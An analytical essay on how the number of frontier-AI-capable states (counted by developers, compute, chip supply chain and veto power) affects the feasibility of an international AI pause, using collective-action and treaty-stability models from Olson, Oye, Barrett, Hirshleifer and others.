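# How the number of frontier-capable states affects the feasibility of a coordinated AI pause

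## The claim that fewer capable states make a pause easier

An AI pause is a binding agreement among governments to halt or cap the development of AI systems beyond a set level, for a fixed or open-ended period. Each government would have some way to check that the others comply. People who want a pause cite dangers such as mass unemployment and new biological weapons. Many worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, because its makers might be unable to control it.

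Very few states have the chips, skilled people and firms to build frontier systems, meaning those at or near the best in the world. The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. Many proponents of a pause therefore conclude that governments can agree on and enforce one more easily now than after the capability has spread. A detailed example is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence.

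### A pause and its neighbours

A slowdown reduces the pace of progress without limiting how far developers can go. A ban on particular capabilities, such as helping to design pathogens, lets general development continue. In a voluntary halt, companies or scientists stop by choice, and nobody can hold them to it. The usual precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed to refrain from certain experiments with recombinant DNA. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a MIRI article on the companion site to the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions Asilomar but expresses doubt that AI researchers would follow its example. It argues that legal restrictions will almost certainly be necessary, given the money at stake and the companies' record.

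Most designs for a pause work through compute, the computing capacity that developers use to build and run AI systems. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates three uses of compute: research, training, and inference, which is running a finished model for its users. Engineers measure compute in chips or in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. A training run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. Its total FLOP is a rough measure of its scale.

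Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost around $30,000 in mid-2025 and which analysts still use as a unit of computing power, can do about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at its peak. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. At half their peak speed, a thousand H100s would need about three months to do that much computation, and a hundred thousand would need less than a day.

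A cap on FLOP would not by itself stop progress, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models trained under the cap (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Scher and colleagues estimate that, on past trends, the FLOP needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years under an unchanged cap, a developer could train a model that would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start. A compute cap alone is therefore closer to a slowdown than a pause. The MIRI draft meets the definition of a pause because it adds legal limits on research to its cap on training runs.

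### What the proponents claim

In the MIRI draft, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues write that the agreement's responsiveness and flexibility are "maximized by limiting the number of parties required to modify it". This sentence is about who must consent when the rules change, and does not claim that a pause works best with few members. They immediately add that the coalition should grow to include as many countries as possible, and they also write that a halt, to be effective, "must extend to all countries".

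Other passages support the broader claim that a pause is easier while few states are capable. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states because of the two countries' influence. They warn that delay will let hardware spread and loosen bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the concentration and complexity of that supply chain "makes halting advanced AI development easier than one might expect", and that stopping "gets harder every month". The two texts are hardly independent, since MIRI's governance team contributed to both.

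These passages concern votes on a council, influence over other governments, and control of a few suppliers. The states that matter differ in each case.

### Five ways of counting the few

Depending on what one counts, the answer for late 2026 runs from two states to nearly fifty.

| States that... | Number in late 2026 | Contested cases |
|---|---|---|
| host frontier developers | 2 | France, South Korea, United Kingdom, United Arab Emirates |
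| hold large clusters of AI chips | 2, then a long tail | Malaysia, the Gulf states, India |
| host steps of chip production | 5 or 6 at the narrowest points; up to 47 in the wider AI supply chain | Taiwan, Switzerland, Vietnam |
| could reach the frontier during a pause | 2 if the pause lasts months; perhaps a dozen if it lasts a decade | Any rich state that can buy chips |
| could block an agreement | 2 on paper; at least 6 in practice | Malaysia and other hosts of rented chips |

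The number of developers is the least disputed part of the claim. The analyst Dror Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all estimated training compute. The database covers only selected models, and his calculation leaves out those without a compute estimate. Developers elsewhere also train general-purpose systems, including Mistral in France, Naver in South Korea, Cohere in Canada and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

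However, "notable" is a lower bar than "frontier", so counting notable systems can make more states look frontier-capable. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* includes any system trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, which a developer can do for some hundreds of thousands of dollars. The United Kingdom is hard to classify for another reason, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London but its parent company is American.

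How far a state can trail the leader and still count as frontier-capable depends on the length of the pause, so the lag between the two leading states matters. Analysts measure this lag as the time between a leading American model and the first Chinese model of similar ability. Finke uses about seven months, citing Luke Emberson of Epoch AI. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

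A lag of six or seven months is a reasonable estimate of how long Chinese developers would need to catch up if American developers stopped, but a poor guide to how fast they would advance afterward, with no stronger model to learn from. Published figures also leave out any models that companies in either country keep for internal use.

Chinese developers manage this with a small share of the world's chips. Customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The gap is widening, as the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese press report on the same data. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but they are weaker on average. Counted by owner, China's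 share of compute is lower still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, when five American cloud companies held 71%.

China also has only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres in operation or under construction, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

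All the Chinese figures are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because outsiders can verify only some of the clusters. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute. An error of that size would leave the United States in first place, but it could matter a good deal to inspectors who had to find every cluster.

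Outside the two leaders, countries' shares of the world's AI compute are small. A Hindi-language explainer on the Indian news site ABP Live puts India's share at 1.6%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that European AI data centres will draw about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, mostly in the Nordic countries.

Malaysia is the hardest case to classify. It hosts large data centres, some of which rent American chips to Chinese firms that cannot legally import them. *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), a Brazilian news report from iG, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2026 about 24% of China's computing capacity would come from rented access to data centres abroad, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk,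 put the share at about a fifth in November 2026, and at a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule, effective three days later, that requires licences for supplying chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than a small cluster's worth of compute. Existing providers have ninety days to obtain them. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule. For now Malaysia holds chips but has no frontier developer of its own, and its inspectors can reach part of China's computing capacity that Chinese inspectors cannot.

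The Gulf states are in a similar position but have more money. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia with Malaysia, India, Indonesia and Singapore among the states that had staked their AI ambitions on access to more compute.

A different set of states makes the chips. closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned industry briefing, describes the usual division of labour: American firms design the chips, the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, Japan supplies key materials, Taiwan does most of the advanced manufacturing, and South Korea makes most of the specialised memory. China is a sixth state with its own chip producers, although Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia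 in 2026. Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty beside China under its own name, because Beijing claims the island and most governments do not recognise it as a state.

Counting countries across the AI supply chain gives a much larger number. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 14 layers and profile 47 countries and territories. They separate where firms are headquartered from where production happens. Swiss-based companies hold nine positions in the chain, while Switzerland itself hosts one. Vietnamese firms hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. They caution that neither a headquarters nor a production site establishes that a government controls the activity. A country that hosts a chokepoint may therefore have less power over a pause than its position in the chain suggests.

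The longer a pause lasts, the more states could reach the frontier during it. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build would take twelve. A state that already has engineers and can buy chips might therefore need about a year for the hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably reach today's frontier in a couple of years. They want a halt that could last decades. Over that time, the candidates would include France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, Israel and the richer Gulf states, making about a dozen with the United States and China.

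Current trends point the same way. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's capacity will grow from 2 gigawatts to almost 21 by 2031, with France holding the largest share. A coalition that cut off the supply of chips would break those trends, so the forecast of a dozen capable states applies to a pause that does not restrict chip sales.

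Under the MIRI draft, two states on the Executive Council could block an agreement. Finke assumes a treaty signed by China and all the members of NATO, so any of 33 governments could refuse to join or withdraw. In practice, a pause that controls the supply of chips also needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and a pause that inspects chips already in use needs the cooperation of the governments of the countries where those chips are located.

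### The argument in four premises

The case for acting while few states are capable has four premises, and each could be false while the others hold.

1. Fewer parties cooperate more easily. This fails if a pair of rivals finds it harder to trust each other than a larger group does, a possibility that the theory of collective action leaves open.
2. The few can stop the rest. This fails if outsiders can rent, smuggle or make enough chips, or if better algorithms cut the number they need.
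3. Exclusion does not create new capable states. This fails if states that lose access to chips respond by building an industry of their own.
4. The few would themselves agree. This fails if either leader expects to gain more from winning the race than from stopping it.

If all four hold, a pause is easier to reach and keep today than it will be after the capability spreads. The third and fourth already have critics. The CSIS paper warned that American limits on chip exports could lead to an alternative set of AI technologies with China as the leading contributor. On the fourth, the concentration that proponents of a pause see as an opening for agreement can also look like an advantage to press. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) see a "narrow window" for democracies to pull ahead.

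Neither the US nor China seems to expect its share of global computing power to fall, so neither government has an obvious reason to freeze the present balance. IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent predicting that the American share will rise from half in 2025 to 80% in 2028, with 15% for China. "We have to stay ahead," he said. Li's *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026) reports that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering puts China's share at 21% now and expects 30% by 2030. Both men use broader measures than Epoch AI does, and perhaps different ones from each other, but each expects his own country's share to rise.

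The argument's premises also refer to different groups of states. Cooperation is easier when fewer governments can block a deal. The states that make chips and chip-making machines hold most of the power to stop others, and willingness to stop matters most in the United States and China, the two states with frontier developers. Only the United States plainly belongs to all three groups. China hosts frontier developers and can block any agreement, but it depends on foreign technology for its best chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan control chokepoints in chip production but host no frontier developer. A deal between the United States and China would involve the fewest possible negotiators, but they would need several other governments to enforce it.

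## How group size affects cooperation

The usual argument that fewer parties cooperate more easily comes from economics, where it was developed for taxpayers, firms and trade unions rather than states. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people in a large group usually would not act on a common interest, even if every one of them would gain. Many social scientists had taken for granted that they would.

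### Olson's argument

A collective good is a benefit that reaches every member of a group, including those who did nothing to bring it about. If a few landowners campaign for lower property taxes and win, all landowners pay less. Each landowner would like the campaign to happen but would prefer that someone else pay for it.

Olson asked when one member of a group would pay for a shared good even if no one else did. Suppose the good costs K and is worth V to the whole group, and one member receives a fraction F of that value. A member who pays the full cost gains only if F × V is greater than K, which means F must be greater than K/V. Group size affects this condition through F, because the members' fractions add up to one and the average fraction is therefore smaller in a larger group.

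Suppose a satellite system for finding hidden data centres would be worth 100 to a group of states and would cost 20. A state that receives 40 of the benefit gains 20 by paying for the whole system, so it will probably do so, and the others get the system free. If instead twenty states receive 5 each, any state that paid alone would lose 15. All twenty would be better off if they split the bill at 1 each, but none has a reason to pay first.

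Olson distinguished three kinds of group. In a privileged group, at least one member would gain even if it provided the good alone, as the state with 40 would. In an intermediate group, no member would, but the group is small enough that each member notices when another stops contributing. A member may keep contributing because it fears that the others will stop if it does. A latent group is so large that nobody notices one member's contribution, and it gets the good only if someone coerces the members or rewards those who contribute.

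The groups that matter for a pause have between two and about fifty states, and governments can usually tell whether another government is contributing. Almost any coalition of states would therefore be privileged or intermediate in Olson's terms. Olson confidently predicted failure only for latent groups, and he thought an intermediate group could succeed or fail. His theory gives a reason to expect two states to do better than twelve, but it does not give a number at which cooperation stops.

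Even a small group supplies too little of the good. The state with 40% of the benefit will stop spending on satellites when another dollar brings the group less than $2.50, because its own share of that is less than a dollar. The group would gain from more spending until another dollar brought it only a dollar. Smaller members already get the large member's satellites free, so they have little reason to add their own. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested that it could help explain why large countries pay a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations.

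How unequally states share the benefit can matter more than how many states there are. Six states that each receive a sixth of the benefit would each lose by buying the system alone, but a group of twenty would get it if one state received 40% of the benefit. In a review of Olson's influence after fifty years, Congleton (2015) argues that politics, technology and culture also help determine which groups can act.

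Olson also cited the researcher John James, who found that in one large bank the subgroups that took action had 6.5 members on average, while those that did not had 14. But the bank's secretary explained that it kept committees small when it wanted action and made them larger when it wanted opinions, so the task may have determined the size. The finding is therefore weak support for a small governing council like the one in the MIRI draft treaty.

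### When sharing does not use up the benefit

Olson's argument that each member's share of a benefit shrinks as the group grows applies only when members divide the benefit among themselves. Some benefits are not divided this way. For example, if a pause prevented a catastrophe, Brazil's safety would not reduce India's.

Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, examined how much difference this makes. When sharing does not use up a good, the total amount that a group supplies can rise as the group grows, even though it falls further short of the best amount. Suppose that each member has an income of 100 and would spend half of it on the shared good if it were alone. Two such members, each adjusting to what the other gives, will contribute about 33 each, or 67 together. Ten members will contribute about 9 each, or 91 together. The best outcome would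 be for each to give 50, which makes 100 for the pair and 500 for the ten.[^]

The larger group has more of the good in total, but less than a fifth of the best amount for its size, compared with two-thirds for the smaller group. Whether the total or the share matters more depends on the good. For satellites the total matters, because 91 units of coverage would reveal more data centres than 67. Olson conceded that a large group might supply itself with a little of a good whose cost did not rise with membership, but he thought such cases trivial in practice. Preventing a catastrophe is a fairly plausible exception, because protecting one more country from it might cost nothing.

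Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modeled groups that compete for a prize, as lobbies do, and assumed that the cost of effort rises more than in proportion to the effort. If cost rises with the square of effort or faster, larger groups do better, however private the prize. This is partly because many members can each do a little. If the cost is the square of effort, one member who supplies ten units bears a cost of 100, while ten members who supply one unit each bear a total cost of 10. This could apply to a coalition pressing a reluctant state to join a pause. One government that cut all its trade with that state might seriously harm itself, whereas thirty governments could each restrict a little.

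The political scientist Russell Hardin argued in *Collective Action* (1982) that cooperation often depends on the size of the smallest subgroup that would gain from supplying the good even if everyone else contributed nothing. He called this size *k*. In the example of twenty states with 5 each, *k* is five, because five states acting alone would each pay 4 and receive 5. If another hundred states joined and each also received 5, *k* would still be five. A large group with a small *k* may therefore do better than a small group in which everyone has to take part. Olson had also noticed that a subset could be enough, but he expected its members to keep bargaining with the others to spread the cost.

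### A pause as joint restraint

In all these models, members contribute to a shared good, and one rich member or a small subgroup can provide enough of it. A pause requires each state to hold back, and no state can do that for another. If the United States stopped alone, it would delay frontier development only until Chinese developers caught up, and it could not lengthen that delay by restraining itself further. No group, even a group of two, is privileged with respect to a pause, because *k* includes every state that could reach the frontier while the pause lasts. Economists call such goods weakest-link goods and have a separate theory of who joins agreements to provide them.

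Olson's analysis of cartels, in another part of his book, fits better. A cartel is a group of firms that limit production to keep the price high, and he treated that high price as their collective good. A firm gains by cutting production alone only if its market share is large enough. If a 1% cut in the industry's output raises the price by 4%, for example, the firm needs at least a quarter of all sales. Smaller firms need an agreement, but a firm that stays outside it can expand its output and take the customers the others have given up. Olson concluded that a cartel almost always needs every firm in the industry to take part. Each firm then has an incentive to hold out for a larger share of the gains, which makes agreement less likely.

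A pause has the same problem as a cartel if a state outside it can build what the members have given up. Each additional capable state is another government whose consent the coalition needs and which can demand concessions in return. The number of capable states therefore matters for restraint, though for a different reason than in Olson's better-known argument. The comparison with cartels has limits, because firms in a cartel want their competitors to leave the industry, while members of a pause lose nothing when another country also becomes safer. Members may still compete for the wealth and military power that AI would bring.

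Olson allowed one exception to the rule that every firm must take part in a cartel. If an outside firm's costs rise steeply as it expands, it cannot take over much of the market, and the cartel may survive. Proponents of a pause enforced through chips rely on a similar limit, since a state with few chips and no way to buy more could not take over the work that American and Chinese developers had stopped. How long that limit would last depends on the supply of chips rather than on the number of states.

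Some parts of a pause are ordinary collective goods that a single government can pay for, such as satellites, research into better inspection methods, or aid to countries that lose business by joining. Olson's original argument implies that a state with a large enough interest in the pause would pay for these even if dozens of others contributed nothing.

### Bargaining, monitoring and punishment among states

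Firms and citizens can usually ask a court to enforce a contract, but no authority above states can enforce their agreements. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientist Kenneth Oye gave three reasons why cooperation without such an authority gets harder as the number of states grows.

States in a larger group must do more work to find out what the others want and reach terms with them. Two states form one pair, ten form 45, and the 33 governments in Finke's proposed treaty form 528. (For *n* states the number is *n*(*n* − 1)/2.) An international body that gathered reports for everyone would save much of this work, so the number of pairs exaggerates the added burden. Oye compared the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which two governments had to find a common interest, with the crisis of 1914, in which it was hard even to establish which governments mattered.

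A larger group is also more likely to include a state that will not or cannot keep the agreement. Such a state may care little about the future, be too weak at home to carry out its policy, or be unable to tell whether others are cheating. If each state had an independent 5% chance of being such a state, the chance of at least one would be 10% among two states, 40% among ten and 82% among 33. These figures overstate the risk among close allies that tend to stay or leave together. For a pause, this risk matters only for members that could reach the frontier or help someone else reach it.

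The third reason is that retaliation in a large group can also hurt members who cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. If they expect to face the same choice many times, each can deter the other from confessing by threatening to confess in the next round. Oye imagined the same situation with twenty prisoners, where one confession could convict them all on the major charge. A prisoner who retaliated by confessing in the next round would punish the eighteen others who had kept silent along with the one who had not, and those eighteen might then confess too. Similarly, in 1914, retaliating against one member of an alliance meant retaliating against all of it.

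Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) that retaliation deters cheating only if states can identify the cheater, direct the penalty at it, and have enough incentive to punish. If only two states can build frontier models and a model appears that breaks the agreed limit, the state that did not build it can be fairly sure that the other did. With ten such states, it may have nine suspects, some of which may have rented the chips in an eleventh country. Punishment is also a collective good, so each state would prefer that another cut its trade with the offender.

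If a state breaches a pause, the most obvious retaliation is for other governments to restart their own training, but that raises the danger for every state that kept its word. Cutting off the offender's supply of chips is more precise because it hurts that state far more than the rest. Oye thought that international institutions could help states retaliate more precisely by defining what counts as a breach and organising penalties against the offender. His example was CoCom, the committee through which Japan and the NATO countries agreed which goods to withhold from the Soviet Union. However, creating such an institution takes a great deal of cooperation.

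Governments can also cut the number of parties. Oye warned that this usually reduces the gains as well, and that the states left out may work against the smaller group. In the 1930s, Britain responded to other countries' exclusive trade deals by seeking preferential access to its empire and undermining others' preferential agreements. Cutting the number can work for trade, because a government can open its market to one partner and keep it closed to the rest, but an embargo on a critical technology fails if a single supplier stays out. A ban on selling chips to states outside a pause would be such an embargo.

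### How patient states must be

The prisoner's dilemma can also show how much group size matters. With two states, let T (temptation) be the payoff in one year to a state that secretly continues while the other pauses, C (cooperation) the payoff to each if both pause, and R (racing) the payoff to each if both race. Then T > C > R, and a state that pauses while the other continues does worst. If there were only one year, each state would do better by racing, whatever the other did.

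Now suppose the choice recurs every year and, after any breach, both states race forever. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's, so a more patient state has a higher δ.

- Keeping the agreement is worth C + δC + δ²C + ..., which adds up to C/(1 − δ).
- Breaking it is worth T now and R in every later year, which adds up to T + δR/(1 − δ).

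Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the agreement is at least as good when C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR. Rearranged, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

If T is 5, C is 3 and R is 1, patience must be at least 2/4, or one half. A state at least this patient has no reason to cheat if it expects the other to comply. But if each state expects the other to race, both will race however patient they are.

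The number of states affects the formula indirectly, by changing detection, punishment and the payoffs. If a breach goes unnoticed for *d* years rather than one, the cheater collects T in each of those years, and the condition becomes δ^*d* ≥ (T − C)/(T − R). In the example, the patience needed rises from 0.5 to 0.71 if detection takes two years and to 0.84 if it takes four. If the other states might not retaliate at all, the patience needed with one-year detection is the original 0.5 divided by the probability that they do. It is 0.625 if that probability is 80%. If the probability is below 50%, the patience needed exceeds one, so no state is patient enough.

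Larger groups are likely to do worse on both, though how much worse depends on inspections. Ten states with good inspections could find a breach sooner than two states that bar each other's inspectors.

Adding states can make a pause harder or easier to sustain, depending here too on whether sharing uses up the benefit. Suppose that pausing costs a state 0.6 a year, that each state's pause is worth 1 to the group, split equally, and that one breach ends the pause for good. Two states can then sustain the pause if each values next year's payoff at least 0.2 times as much as this year's, while ten states need a value of 0.56. If each state's pause is instead worth 0.5 to every member, regardless of group size, ten states need only about 0.02, because a cheater would lose the benefit of nine other states' restraint rather than one's.

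Neither version fits a breach that would give the cheater a lasting and decisive lead, because T would then be very large. With T at 100 and the other payoffs as in the first example, the patience needed is 0.98, even for two states. If the winner could prevent any later retaliation, there would be no repeated game.

### More racers without a pause

The number of capable states also affects what happens if they fail to agree. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster.

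A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so it does not mind who wins when *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The parameter µ sets how much capability varies between teams. Cutting corners can decide the race when µ is low, but when µ is high the more capable team usually wins even if others cut corners.

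If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*) when µ is less than *en*, and zero otherwise. Each team weighs the slightly better chance of winning it gets by skimping on safety against the extra danger this creates if it would have won anyway. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less reason to be cautious. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following risks when *e* is 0.5.

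| What each team knows | µ = 0.5, two teams | µ = 0.5, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 78% | 86% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is a race in which capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only low-capability teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is unlikely to be one of them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce their number.

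They also found that the danger is lowest when teams don't know one another's capabilities or their own. This is a problem for a pause that relies on inspections. Inspections help to keep the agreement in place, but if it collapsed, the rivals would start racing with better knowledge of each other than before.

The percentages depend on invented inputs and are not forecasts. Teams are also different from states, because the United States has several frontier developers and a race between two states therefore already involves more than two teams. The model also assumes that being safe gives a team no competitive advantage. A reader objected to this in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, arguing that developers will need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world.

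The model does not include a pause, but R, the payoff from racing, is relevant to one. If more racers make the race more dangerous, R falls, and states need less patience to keep an agreement. In the example above, cutting R from 1 to −1 lowers the required patience from one half to one third. The spread of capability could therefore make a pause harder to negotiate and police while giving each government a stronger reason to want one.

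## Holdouts and the size of a stable treaty

A state that would benefit from a pause may do better by staying outside it while others hold back. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett worked out how many states would join a treaty under these conditions. He looked for self-enforcing treaties, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

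### Barrett's model

All the states in the model are identical, and each decides whether to hold back. A state that holds back loses c, and its restraint is worth b to every state, including those that don't hold back. If z states hold back, each of them gets bz − c, and each of the others gets bz. No state would hold back alone, because c is larger than b, but all would be better off if all did.

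The members of a treaty decide together. With k members, their joint restraint is worth kb to each, so it leaves them better off only if kb is greater than c. The stable size is the smallest whole number above c/b.

If b is 1 and c is 2.5, that number is three. Two members would each get 2 − 2.5, a loss, so they would not hold back. Three members each get 0.5. If one left, the other two would stop holding back, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to zero. A fourth state gets 3 by staying outside and would get only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by joining. These payoffs don't depend on the total number of states, so the treaty has three members whether there are ten states or 190. It achieves 30% of the gain from full membership if there are ten states, but less than 2% if there are 190.

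In this example, three is both Hardin's *k*, the smallest number of states that gain by acting even if no others join, and the largest number that the treaty can keep as members in Barrett's model.

The stable size shrinks as restraint becomes more valuable, which is bad for pollution treaties. In one of Barrett's examples, each state's restraint costs it 149 (c) and gives every state a benefit of 1 (b). A world of 150 states can then sustain full cooperation, but each state's net gain is only 1. If the cost were 2.5, full cooperation would give each state a net gain of 147.5, but only three states would join.

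Repeating the game does not remove the limit. The earlier example of a repeated race assumed that states would race forever after a breach, but Barrett points out that they would have good reason to forgive the offender and resume cooperating. Consider a case where one state cheats for a year and then makes amends by holding back for a year while the others race. With three states, each of the other two gets 1 during the punishment and would get only 0.5 by resuming cooperation at once, so they carry out the punishment. With four states, each would do better by resuming at once, which gives 1.5, so the threat to punish is not credible. Between two states the threat is always credible in this model, which gives some support to a pause that needs only the United States and China.

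Environmental agreements have 25 members on average, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, which is far more than three. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett explains that states can all join a treaty and still free ride by each doing too little. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, committed 35 countries to cut emissions by an average of 5%. A pause could similarly attract many signatories if its limit were higher than anything they planned to build. The prediction of small treaties may also be less general than it looks. Karp and Simon (2012) note in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that it came from models with particular formulas for costs and benefits.

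### When one holdout is enough

A state that built an uncontrollable AI while others paused would suffer the resulting disaster along with everyone else, unlike a free rider in a pollution treaty, which enjoys the clean air that others pay for.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) gave the name "weakest-link" to goods whose supply equals the smallest contribution. For example, a line of dykes protects an island only as well as its lowest section does. Any one contributor can limit the total, and Hirshleifer showed that groups come closer to the best amount under this rule than they do when contributions add up. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer) found that people free ride least under this rule.

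MIRI relies on the same idea in a second draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion site to its book. A note in the draft compares a single superintelligence built by a non-member to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* has separate chapters on weakest links and on mutual restraint, which means agreeing what states ought not to do. A pause fits both categories if one state's refusal can undo it.

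Suppose each capable state loses 2.5 by pausing and gains 10 only if all of them pause. If all the others pause, a state gets 7.5 by joining them and nothing by racing, because racing brings on the disaster that the pause would have prevented. So no state wants to free ride. But if any other state races, a state that pauses loses 2.5 and achieves nothing. It is therefore stable for all the states to pause, and also for all of them to race. A state will pause only if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that all the others will.

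Oye warns that a larger group is more likely to include an unwilling state, which matters especially here because one such state ruins the pause. If states decide independently, the chance that all are willing is the product of their separate chances.

| Chance that each state is willing | Two states | Five states | Ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
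| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

The number of states matters a great deal in the middle row and little in the bottom one. Two doubtful states are also less likely to agree than ten fairly willing ones. A high chance of failure can discourage willing states too. If each state is 90% likely to be willing, and a willing state will pause only if it is at least 25% confident that all the others will, willing states will pause in a group of up to 14 but not in a group of 15.

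States are unlikely to decide independently, because an accident that frightened one government would probably frighten others. Suppose there is an even chance of such an accident, and that each state is 98% likely to be willing if it happens and 82% likely if it does not. Each state is still 90% likely to be willing overall, but the chance that all ten are willing rises to 48%, from 35% if they decided independently. If all ten followed one leader, the chance would be 90%. With only two states, the shared risk barely changes the chance that both are willing. Most of the states that might reach the frontier during a long pause are American allies, so the table probably overstates the harm that adding them would do.

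Between rivals, the table can instead overestimate the chance that both will agree to pause. Suppose two states are equally likely to be ahead, and the one ahead always refuses to pause while the one behind always agrees. Each is willing half the time, but they are never willing together, so the chance that both agree is zero, not the table's 25%.

### When the weakest-link picture fails

A holdout matters only if it could reach the frontier before the pause ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative model in which a country six months behind needs about twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. A country several years behind could ignore a one-year pause without endangering it, but could not safely be left out of a pause meant to last decades.

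A single racing state also might not be certain to cause a disaster. If each racing state had an independent 10% chance of causing one, ten would create a 65% risk and one a 10% risk. Nine states would then gain a lot by pausing even if the tenth did not. The tenth would get most of that safety while continuing to race, so the free-riding problem in Barrett's pollution treaties would return.

A large enough prize for winning also brings back the prisoner's dilemma, even if every state would suffer in a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −C, and a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything.

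For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races even if the other pauses. Both would prefer a joint pause, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects a race.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

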